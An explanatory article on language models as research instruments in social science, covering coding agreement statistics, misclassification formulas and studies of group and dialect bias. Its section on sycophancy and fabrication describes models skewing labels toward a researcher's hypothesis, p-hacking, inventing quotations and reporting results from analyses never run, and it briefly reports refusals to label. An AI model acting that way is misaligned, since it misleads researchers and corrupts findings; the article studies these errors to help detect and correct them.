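# Reliability of language models in social science analysis: sycophancy, fabrication and bias as measurement error

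## What is being measured when a language model analyses social data?

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly, then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Social scientists use them for coding, which here means assigning categories to passages of text according to their meaning, and for statistical analysis, for which the model writes and runs its own programs. A model that does this step after step, without an instruction for each step, is called an agent. Software companies sell these systems as "coding agents", where "coding" means programming.

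In both jobs, the researcher uses the model as a measuring instrument, giving it interviews or survey records and getting back a value. As with any instrument, the researcher can ask how large its errors are, whether they tend to go in one direction, and whether they are large enough to change a finding.

The practice is already common. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, and 20% used an agent more than once a week. Agent use ranged from 39% among economists to 4% in education research. Anthropic makes Claude and the agent Claude Code, and recruited respondents for a study that offered access to Claude, so the sample probably leans towards people who like these tools. Anthropic's follow-up, *Can coding agents accelerate social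 science?* (2026), reports that regular use of agents had reached 40% by October. In the follow-up, the company also gave 400 researchers free access to Claude Code.

Two independent surveys also measured researchers' use of AI. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a society of policy researchers, collected 322 responses in April and May 2026 from whoever chose to answer. APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 84% had used general-purpose AI assistants in the previous year. The itemised answers in APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results* show that 29% used AI programming tools or agents, and they add up to 46% who had tried AI for qualitative or text analysis and 57% for data analysis. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) found lower use a year earlier among people who had not volunteered out of interest. It surveyed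 433 authors from 50 sociology journals in the first half of 2025. About 34% had used generative AI for help with writing. For analysis, the share was 22% among authors who work with computational methods and 14% among the rest.

### Two examples

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists read some of the transcripts closely and wrote a codebook, which defines each category and sets rules for when it applies. They coded 789 interviews by hand. The researchers then had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 do the same coding, one question and answer at a time.

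The prompt (the written instruction to the model) limited the label "religious aspiration" to parents who explicitly wish for a religious future for their child, such as becoming an Islamic scholar or a hafiz, someone who knows the Quran by heart. Religious activities the child already did were excluded. The prompt then gave four worked examples, each with its reasoning, followed by a new exchange. In it, a parent said that a son in his first year of school was still in Noorani, an elementary Quran class, would go on to train as a hafiz, and would one day teach in a madrasa. All three models labelled this "religious aspiration". That looks right, though a strict reader of the codebook might hesitate because the boy had already started religious schooling.

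Researchers hand over far more of the study when a model does the statistical work. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the hypothesis that immigration lowers public support for social policy to two agents, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents also received national figures on immigration and the economy, and data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries the same questions. Each agent then worked alone to write a plan, choose the variables, countries and statistical methods, write and run the program, and produce a table of estimates and a written conclusion. A specification is one complete set of such choices, and Claude Code tried an average of 53 per run.

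### Four outputs that can be wrong

Projects like these produce labels, quotations, estimates and verdicts. A label is wrong when the model marks a passage that does not fit the codebook's definition, or fails to mark one that does.

A researcher writing up interviews wants a quotation to back each claim, and can ask a model that has just read the transcripts to supply one. The model may copy the passage exactly, tidy the grammar, combine the words of two speakers, or write a sentence that nobody said.

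An estimate is the number that a statistical analysis produces, for instance how far support for public pensions falls as the immigrant share of the population rises. It can be wrong even when the program runs without an error message, which Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, call a silent failure. This could easily happen with the 1996 survey in the immigration example, whose data file records a missing answer on household income as 999,996. A program that reads this code as a real value gives everyone who didn't answer an income of 999,996. When Alizadeh and colleagues had the agents reproduce a published study without its original program, the runs differed in how they handled this code and three other undocumented choices, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

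The verdict is the final statement of whether the data support the hypothesis. Reaching it from dozens of estimates requires a rule, such as requiring that at least four of six survey items show a statistically significant negative effect. Without such a rule, the same estimates can lead to either verdict. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans set a rule in advance, and none of Codex's did. Human researchers also have this problem. When 73 teams earlier tested the same hypothesis on the same data, the share of supportive results in a team's analysis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

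### Error, reliability and validity

Measurement error is the difference between the value a study records and the value it is meant to record. Random error has no consistent direction, so it largely cancels in a simple average over many passages, though it may not in a comparison or a regression. Systematic error shifts results in one direction. For example, a model that treats every mention of God as a religious aspiration will overcount religious aspirations, and adding more interviews will not correct this.

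Differential error is error whose rate depends on another variable in the analysis. Suppose that refugees mention God more often than their hosts do, regardless of what they want for their children. A model that treats mentions of God as evidence of those hopes would make more mistakes about refugees, and the results would show a difference in how people speak as a difference in what they hope for. Ashwin and colleagues call this "bias", meaning errors that are not random with respect to the interviewee's characteristics, and they found it in the models they tested.

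An instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading when the measurement is repeated, and valid if that reading captures the concept the researcher has in mind. Reliability is comparatively easy to get from a language model. Researchers can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. In *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) suggest a value at or near zero for coding, though they add that many commercial services still do not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs. Consistent labels can still be invalid. For example, the codebook in the refugee study reserves "aspiration" for intangible goals, such as living with dignity, and treats the wish that a child become a doctor as "ambition", so a model that always labels that wish "aspiration" would be consistently wrong.

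Survey researchers have long tested their questionnaires for both properties. It was still unclear how far those tests apply to a model's output when *Addressing LLM-related Measurement Error in Social Science Modeling Research* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2024) examined the question. Much of the methods literature has not addressed this question. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 on using language models to code social science texts. Of these, 85 recommended the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validation.

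### Deductive and inductive coding

Calling a result an error assumes that there is a correct value. That assumption is reasonable in deductive coding, because the categories exist beforehand and the coder only decides whether a passage fits. In inductive coding, the researcher reads first and develops the categories from the text. Many projects do both. In the refugee study, sociologists derived their codebook from close reading and then applied it to hundreds of interviews.

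Thematic analysis is a common way of working inductively. Salgado and colleagues list its stages as becoming familiar with the material, coding it, generating themes from the codes, refining the themes and writing up. Many researchers who work this way would object to describing it as measurement at all. Salgado and colleagues start from the view that meaning arises in the encounter between researcher and data, so interpretation depends on theory and on the researcher's own experience. On this view, two careful analysts may find different themes in the same interviews without either making a measurement error. This objection is serious for themes, but it doesn't apply to quotations, which are either in the transcript or not, and it applies little to deductive labels, where the researchers have committed to a definition.

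### Agreement between coders

The usual check on deductive labels is to have two coders label the same passages and compare the results. When one coder is a model, the other, usually a trained person, provides the reference labels. The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of passages on which the two labels match, but it is misleading when a category is rare. If a person and a model each mark 20 of 1,000 passages as religious aspiration, and only five of those passages are the same, their labels still match on 97% of passages.

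| | Model marks it | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person marks it | 5 | 15 |
| Person does not | 15 | 965 |

The two agree on 970 passages, or 97%. But if the person is right, the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it marks, is only 25%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unmarked, is 98.5%, and overall agreement is high because nearly all the passages are non-cases. A model that never used the category would agree with the person more often, on 98% of passages.

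Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each category:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder marks 2% of the passages, so p_e is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, and kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The model that never used the category would get 0.

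Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two coders and unordered categories, it is close to kappa (0.24 in the example). Its advantage is that it also works with several coders and with missing labels, and when categories have an order, it can treat confusing "low" with "high" as worse than confusing "low" with "medium".

Kappa changes with the frequency of the category even when the coder's skill stays the same. A coder with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.85 if half the passages belong to the category, but about 0.40 if one in fifty does. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore worth reporting alongside any agreement statistic. High agreement between a model and a person does not show that the model is right, because the person may be wrong too.

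### Sycophancy, fabrication and social bias

Sycophancy is a shift in a model's answer away from accuracy and towards what the user seems to believe or want. It can distort labels if the prompt reveals the hypothesis. It can distort an estimate through p-hacking, which means trying specifications until one gives a statistically significant result and reporting that one. Verdicts are the most vulnerable, because wording a conclusion involves judgement even when every number in the table is correct.

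A language model fabricates when it presents a quotation, source, number or result that the data do not contain. Invented quotations are the obvious case, but a model can also report a coefficient from an analysis it never ran.

Social bias means systematic differences in how a model treats groups, dialects or political positions. It affects an analysis mainly through the labels the model assigns. If the group that the model misjudges is also a variable in the study, the labelling error is differential and carries over into the estimates.

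### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Researchers usually use the labels as data for a further calculation, called the downstream analysis, which might compare how often refugees and hosts voice religious aspirations. Almost any sample will show some difference by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the population contained none, and by convention a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05. An ordinary significance test treats every label as correct.

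Baumann and colleagues sort the wrong conclusions that can result from a model's labels into four types. In a Type I error, or false positive, the analysis shows a significant difference between refugees and hosts where none exists. In a Type II error, or false negative, the analysis misses a real difference. In a Type S (sign) error, the difference is significant but in the wrong direction, so that hosts appear to voice religious hopes more often when in fact refugees do. In a Type M (magnitude) error, the direction is right but the size is wrong, usually exaggerated. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, models missed true effects more often than they produced false ones, although debates about p-hacking focus on false positives.

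## How does a labelling error become a wrong finding?

Many findings from coded text are comparisons of shares, such as the shares of refugees and of hosts who voice a religious aspiration. How a model's errors change those shares depends on its sensitivity and specificity. Epidemiologists worked out the arithmetic decades ago for medical tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people.

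### From the true share to the measured share

Let p be the true share of texts that belong to a category. The model marks the cases it detects, which make up p × sensitivity of all texts. It also marks some non-cases by mistake, and these make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The measured share m is the sum:

m = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the same expression for the prevalence of a disease.

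Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 1,000 texts, of which 200 are cases. It detects 180 of them and wrongly marks 40 of the other 800, so it records 220 cases, or 22% instead of 20%. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts are cases, it detects 18 and wrongly marks 49. The measured share is then 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. When a category is rare, specificity affects the measured share far more than sensitivity does, because almost every text is a non-case that the model could wrongly mark.

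Misses and false positives can also cancel out. Among 900 texts with 300 cases, this model misses 30 and wrongly adds 30, so its total is right. A more accurate model can have a worse total. For example, one model might miss 100 cases and wrongly add 100, while another misses none and wrongly adds 150. The second makes 150 errors rather than 200, but its total is 150 too high, while the first model's total is correct. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) warn in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that counting a program's labels can have this effect.

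### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Suppose the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups. Subtracting one measured share from the other gives

m₁ − m₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the same model, a true share of 30% is measured as 30.5% and a true share of 20% as 22%. The measured difference is 8.5 points instead of 10, because the labelling errors multiply the true difference by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. If a model marks non-cases as often as it marks cases, this factor is zero and the labels contain no information about the difference.

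Gullen, Bearman and Johnson found this formula somewhat reassuring in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968). Errors of this kind never enlarge a difference, and they keep its direction as long as each error rate is below 50%. They cause researchers to miss or underestimate effects, which a larger sample can partly compensate for. Detecting the 8.5-point difference as reliably as the 10-point one takes about 43% more texts.

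The measured difference between groups shrinks further if the grouping also contains errors, for example because a model guessed each speaker's gender from the transcript. Gullen and colleagues describe a case with two equally large groups and 10% error in both directions on both variables, in which only 64% of the true difference remains.

Labelling errors affect ratios differently. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows that low sensitivity alone leaves a ratio unchanged, because it removes the same fraction of cases from each group. Imperfect specificity pulls the ratio towards 1, so the true ratio of 1.5 in the example above becomes 1.39.

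### Unequal error rates create a difference

Now suppose that the two groups have the same true share, and that the model makes more false positives in one of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True cases | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cases detected | 900 | 900 |
| Non-cases wrongly marked | 200 | 400 |
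| Measured share | 22% | 26% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |

The labels show a gap of 4 points where none exists. Its standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 5,000 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 5,000), or about 0.85 points. The gap is nearly five standard errors from zero, so it would be highly significant in an ordinary test.

More texts make this worse. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that the analysis treats as compatible with the data. For a measured gap of 4 points, it depends on the sample size as follows:

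| Texts per group | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 500 | −1.3 to 9.3 |
| 5,000 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 50,000 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With 500 texts per group, the interval still includes the true value, zero. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but the model keeps making the same mistakes, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. This is a practical problem because language models make it cheap to label 50,000 texts instead of 500.

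When the true shares are equal, the false gap between B and A is

p × (sensitivity in B − sensitivity in A) + (1 − p) × (specificity in A − specificity in B)

At a true share of 20%, a five-point difference in specificity between two groups creates a 4-point gap in their measured shares, while the same difference in sensitivity creates a gap of only 1 point. The error rates in the table can also hide a real difference. If the true share were 24.7% in group A and 20% in group B, the measured share would be 26% in both. If the true share in group A were 22%, its measured share would be 23.7%, which would wrongly place it below group B.

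A model can get the overall total right and be equally accurate in two groups, yet still produce a false difference between them. Suppose each group has 5,000 items, of which 1,000 are true cases. In group A the model's only errors are 200 missed cases, and in group B its only errors are 200 items wrongly counted as cases. It is 96% accurate in both groups, and its total of 2,000 cases is correct, but it puts the rate at 16% in group A and 24% in group B when the true rate is 20% in both. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the algebra for numerical scores. If a model scores one group half a point too high and an equally large group half a point too low, its average error is zero, but the difference between the groups is off by a full point.

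Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to compare random labelling errors with errors that differ between groups. They tested whether a new antibiotic raises the risk of an adverse event, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no outcomes. Of three simulated coders, the least accurate flipped 15% of labels at random, yet its estimate of 0.62 was the closest to the true effect. The second was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the events among patients on the new drug and 1% among the others, which gave an estimate of 0.37. The third was 93.8% accurate but missed 3% of the events among patients on the new drug and 30% among the others, which gave an estimate of 1.43.

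Yang and Wang also had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a published trial of a literacy programme. The estimate closest to the published effect of 0.44 was 0.35, and it came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human graders', although the highest correlation among the eight models was 0.73.

### Errors in the outcome and in an explanatory variable

In the examples so far, the label was the outcome, the thing the study tries to explain. A label can also be an explanatory variable. A study might compare the household incomes of parents who voice a religious aspiration with those of parents who don't, using incomes that a survey recorded correctly. The model's mistakes then put some parents in the wrong group, and each group's average income moves towards the other's. If the mistakes have nothing to do with income, the measured difference is

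true difference × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of marked texts that are true cases and b is the share of unmarked texts that are true non-cases. Both depend on how common the category is. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a true share of 20%, the factor is 0.79. At a true share of 2%, it is only 0.27, because most of the marked parents do not belong in the group. With the label as the outcome, the factor for the same model was 0.85 however rare the category.

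An error in one explanatory variable can also distort the estimates for others. Suppose the study estimates how parents' schooling affects income and uses the religious-aspiration label as a control, so it compares parents with the same label. If the label is often wrong, the comparison removes only part of the influence of religious aspiration, and the study attributes some of the rest to schooling. Even random labelling errors have this effect, which can make the schooling estimate too large.

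A model that scores every text one point too high gets the average wrong, but this systematic error does not affect comparisons between texts. Yes/no labels cannot all shift in this way, because a text already labelled "yes" cannot move any higher.

When one model codes both variables from the same passage, its errors can also create a false association between them. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (2026) describes the equivalent in epidemiology, where people report both their exposure and their illness in one questionnaire. Suppose two categories are unrelated and each applies to 20% of passages, but the model misreads a random 5% of passages and marks both categories in them. The second category then appears in 37% of the passages marked with the first and 20% of the rest, a false association of 17 percentage points.

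### Misclassification in studies of online comments

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, showed these effects in real data. They took 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled as toxic or not, and got a second set of labels from Perspective, a toxicity detector made by the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective is an older kind of program than ChatGPT or Claude, but the formulas apply to labels from any source.

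The toxicity detector Perspective matched the majority human view on 92% of comments. It was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, although the correlation was only 0.12. TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran two analyses with Perspective's labels and again with the human ones. The first used toxicity and the number of likes to predict whether a comment disclosed identity. With Perspective's labels, a researcher could get a false negative, wrongly dismissing a direct link between likes and disclosure. The second used likes and disclosure to predict toxicity. Here Perspective's labels produced a false positive, a small negative effect of likes that the human labels did not show.

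TeBlunthuis and colleagues deliberately used weaker classifiers in simulations. A 72% accurate classifier pulled the estimate towards zero when its errors in an explanatory variable were random. A 74% accurate one gave an estimate with the wrong sign when its errors depended on the outcome. Misclassification can therefore reverse a finding, although it is commonly believed only to make findings more cautious. That belief holds for random errors in a simple comparison, but often fails when a model has several explanatory variables or the errors are systematic.

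Researchers have mostly ignored the problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained classifiers on text. Of these, 85% reported how well the classifier performed, but only 19% mentioned misclassification and only one study corrected for it. Their comparison of Perspective's labels with human labels treats the human labels as correct, so some of Perspective's "errors" may be human ones.

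Bisbee and Spirling (2025) are less worried in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*. They studied labels as an explanatory variable and concluded that misclassification is "rarely going to overturn conclusions", because it usually just shrinks an estimate. But the shrinkage can be large. In their example of offensive social media posts, three OpenAI models missed 34% to 42% of the offensive posts and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. With 28% of posts truly offensive, the formula above implies that an estimated difference between offensive and inoffensive posts would shrink by half or slightly more. Bisbee and Spirling also make an exception for errors related to other variables, which they found when models guessed US senators' parties and the outcome was how often the senators tweeted about Covid-19.

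The dispute is therefore mainly about how often errors are differential in practice. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether they are differential in a given study. The researcher needs to measure sensitivity and specificity for each group on a validation sample, and can then use that sample to correct the estimates, for instance with the design-based method of Egami and colleagues.

### Sycophancy, social bias and fabrication in the formulas

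Sycophancy biases labelling errors towards the researcher's hypothesis. Suppose the prompt mentions that the researcher expects refugees to voice more religious aspirations than hosts, and the model labels doubtful passages to match. Its sensitivity might change from 0.90 for both groups to 0.92 for refugees and 0.88 for hosts, and its specificity from 0.95 for both to 0.94 and 0.96. If the true share is 20% in both groups, the measured shares are 23.2% for refugees and 20.8% for hosts. With 5,000 passages per group, this 2.4-point gap is statistically significant. Overall accuracy is still 94% and the overall measured share is still 22%, so the change would not show up in either figure.

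A prompt that leads the model to expect many religious aspirations from everyone would raise the measured share in both groups without creating a false gap between them. The risk of a false gap is greatest when the model can identify both the hypothesis and the speaker's group. Human interviewers face the same risk. The European Food Safety Authority's pesticide panel, in *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings* (2017), describes how interviewers who know who was exposed to a chemical may question those people differently about their health, intentionally or not.

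Social bias makes the error depend on the group, as in the example with groups A and B. It can affect findings even if the group is not a variable in the study. If a model misreads a dialect that is more common among people with little schooling, a comparison by schooling will contain the error too. The same applies to attributes other than ethnicity or dialect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted models' annotations, which could distort any comparison between more and less prestigious firms.

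Fabrication adds values that have no source, so sensitivity and specificity do not describe it. Let f be the fraction of recorded values that the model invented, and g the share of invented values that fall in the category. The measured share becomes

(1 − f) × m + f × g

Suppose half of the invented values fall in the category, the model's other labels are correct, and the true share is 20% in both groups. If 2% of the values are invented in one group and 10% in the other, perhaps because the second group's transcripts have more gaps, the measured shares are 20.6% and 23%. A validation sample drawn from the transcripts would miss the invented passages because it contains only what people said. To find them, the researcher has to take each passage in the model's output and look for it in the transcript.

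## Do the errors depend on who is speaking and on how sensitive the subject is?

The formulas show how much unequal error rates can distort results, but not whether language models' error rates are unequal. The interviews in Cox's Bazar can be used to check this, because sociologists coded 789 of them by hand and a household survey recorded who the parents were.

### The Rohingya interviews

Ashwin and colleagues compared the models' labels with the sociologists' on 19 codes, including religious aspirations, low educational ambitions and a low budget for schooling. The average answer was only 14 words long. For comparison, the researchers trained a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels, a method they call iQual. They held back 200 hand-coded interviews for testing.

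| | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 96.9% | 0.54 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 90.9% | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 85.4% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 85.1% | 0.27 |

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of marked passages that are true cases. It shows differences between the methods more clearly than accuracy does, because many codes are rare. All three language models applied most codes too often, and some far more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about 3 times as common in gpt-3.5-turbo's labels.

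To see whether the errors depended on the speaker, the researchers subtracted the sociologists' label from the model's and tried to predict the difference from the parent's characteristics, including refugee status, age, sex, schooling, income, history of trauma, and the sex of the eldest child. They used an F-test to check whether these characteristics together predicted the errors better than chance would. The characteristics predicted iQual's errors in one code out of 19, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% threshold, but predicted the language models' errors in many codes.

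A model can fail this test without misjudging one group more than another. If a code really is more common in one group, the average error differs between the groups even when the error rates are equal, and the only harm is that the measured difference shrinks.

In the Cox's Bazar interviews, the sociologists' labels showed no significant difference between sons and daughters in how often parents voiced low educational ambitions. With gpt-3.5-turbo's labels, parents voiced them significantly more often for sons. When iQual extended the sociologists' coding to more interviews, low ambitions were more common for daughters, and the difference was marginally significant. Error rates that were equal for sons and daughters would not reverse the difference. The sociologists' labels also showed low ambitions significantly more often among refugees than among hosts, but gpt-3.5-turbo's labels did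 not show that difference.

The comparison favours iQual, which was trained on hundreds of interviews that these sociologists had coded, while the language models were given only a written definition and four examples. Translation may also have affected the results. The models were given machine translations from Bengali, and interviews held in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali during transcription, so refugees' words may have lost more of their meaning than their hosts' did.

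The models are also old. OpenAI and Meta released gpt-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 in 2023, and both have had several generations of successors. In the journal version of the study, published online in 2025, Ashwin and colleagues list Llama 3 from 2024 among the keywords and again find errors related to the interviewees' characteristics. They also soften their advice slightly, from saying in 2023 that training a small model on hand-coded interviews is "probably preferable" to saying it "may be preferable".

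### Hate speech and abortion

The errors could depend on the subject of a text as well as on the speaker. Survey respondents tend to give answers that sound acceptable, a tendency called social desirability bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar tendency in three open models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct. Each has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards.

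The models labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte ran every task with four prompts: a plain one, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a classification function, and one that asked for brief reasoning first. With the plain prompt, the models made opposite errors on hate speech:

| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
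|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets missed | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets wrongly flagged | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| Measured share of hateful tweets (reference: 43.0%) | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Measured share against abortion (reference: 67.5%) | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Zephyr's count of hateful tweets was exactly right because its errors cancelled out. The rates imply that, among 500 tweets, it missed 68 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 68 others.

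The direction of a model's errors also changed from task to task. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the rest. Mistral and Qwen, which labeled far too much text as hate speech, missed 31% and 26% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 17% and 18% of the rest.

On abortion, all three models mislabelled "against" tweets as "none", which made opinion look more moderate than it was. No prompt fixed this. The best result was 53.9%, from Mistral when prompted to reason first. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's result to 37.1% and raised Qwen's slightly, to 46.1%.

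The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the subject's sensitivity, because abortion was the only stance topic, with 280 tweets. Some of those tweets may only hint at their author's view, and a coder who reads literally would label such tweets "none" on any subject. Mistral also did about as well on abortion (an average F1 of 0.65) as on irony (0.62), which is not a sensitive subject. Kotte warns that these error rates may not apply to larger or commercial models.

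### Party labels and nationality

A better test keeps the speakers the same and changes the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, took 200 German-language statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They presented each statement without a party name and then with each of four: the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. Two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

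Adding the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the Freedom Party's lowered it by 15.9 points. A study comparing how these two parties talk about immigration would therefore find a gap of about 30 points even if their sentences were identical. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

The researchers then repeated the test on 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly about less divisive matters. The party name attached to these statements made no difference. The errors thus depended on the combination of speaker and subject, and appeared where a party has a well-known position.

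Knowing the speaker's party may help a coder read a statement more accurately, because "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" means different things from different parties. But if the study is meant to discover how parties differ, labels that already contain the model's expectations about those parties cannot provide independent evidence.

The stated author's nationality can have a similar effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, and varied the stated author. When the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 points on average compared with no named author. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for xAI's Grok 2, and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's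 5-point drop was not significant. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese author would be expected to hold the opposite view.

The pattern was different for statements about the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with those attributed to Chinese authors. The models rated their agreement rather than applying labels from a codebook, so these results are most relevant to studies that ask a model to judge how convincing or reasonable a text is.

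*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that most leading models lean left, mildly or strongly, on polarised topics. This does not necessarily affect the labels they assign, but the paper also cites a study in which GPT-4 classified the political bias of news sources with a slight left-leaning skew compared with people.

The size of the resulting distortion matters more to a researcher than the leaning. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) estimated how much an article's tone towards a topic affects the ideology that coders assign to the article. The estimated effects were regularly larger with labels from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 than with labels from human experts. On partisan topics, the models' labels could still be reliable for the existence and direction of an effect, but not for its size.

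### Names and dialect

The widest test of group bias covers newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment changed only the first name in 211 short self-introductions and asked yes/no questions about the person. Another presented the same 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. On questions that both experiments asked, the share of "yes" answers changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

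| | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The effects of names were small, and only 116 of 2,964 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, by an average of 1.2 points. Even a gap that small would be statistically significant in a study with 50,000 texts per group. The largest average effect favoured a minority. On average, the models rated people with Arab names 7.6 points more hireable than people with white names.

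Dialect had much larger effects. The models were 15 points more likely to label a message angry when it was in African American English, and 9 points more likely to label it toxic. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never associated writers with prison when their introductions were in standard English, but did so in 22% of cases when the same introductions were in dialect.

The gap in professional tone may not be an error, because many readers take standard grammar to be part of what "professional tone" means, and Törnberg had no human labels for the same texts to show how people would rate them. The gaps in anger and toxicity are easier to call errors, because the messages had the same content.

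The design may also exaggerate what would happen in an interview study. One introduction told the model only that the person enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine, so the model had little besides the name on which to base its answer. Forcing a yes/no answer can also turn a slight leaning into a complete switch. But Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that such artificial dialect understates the effects of real speech.

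Törnberg argues that comparing a small sample of labels with human ones is unlikely to reveal these biases. That is true for names but less so for dialect. If a model wrongly marks 10% of non-cases in one group and 25% in the other, a sample of about 100 non-cases per group gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second rate is 12%, the same chance requires nearly 4,000 per group.

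Sensitive questions can also leave gaps in the data. In the dialect experiment, three Gemini models returned only 75% to 80% of the labels, which Törnberg attributes to refusals to judge negative traits. The refusals did not appear to depend on the dialect. If they did in another study, the missing labels would bias the comparison, as wrong labels do.

### Summaries of life stories

Researchers who study interviews often ask models for themes or summaries as well as labels. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) summarise 154 life-story interviews with Black and white Americans and list each person's core values. They then added one sentence to the prompt that stated the person's race and gender, so that any systematic change in the list came from that sentence.

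When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Many of the shifts were small, and Subbiah and colleagues think some of the models may still be good enough to use.

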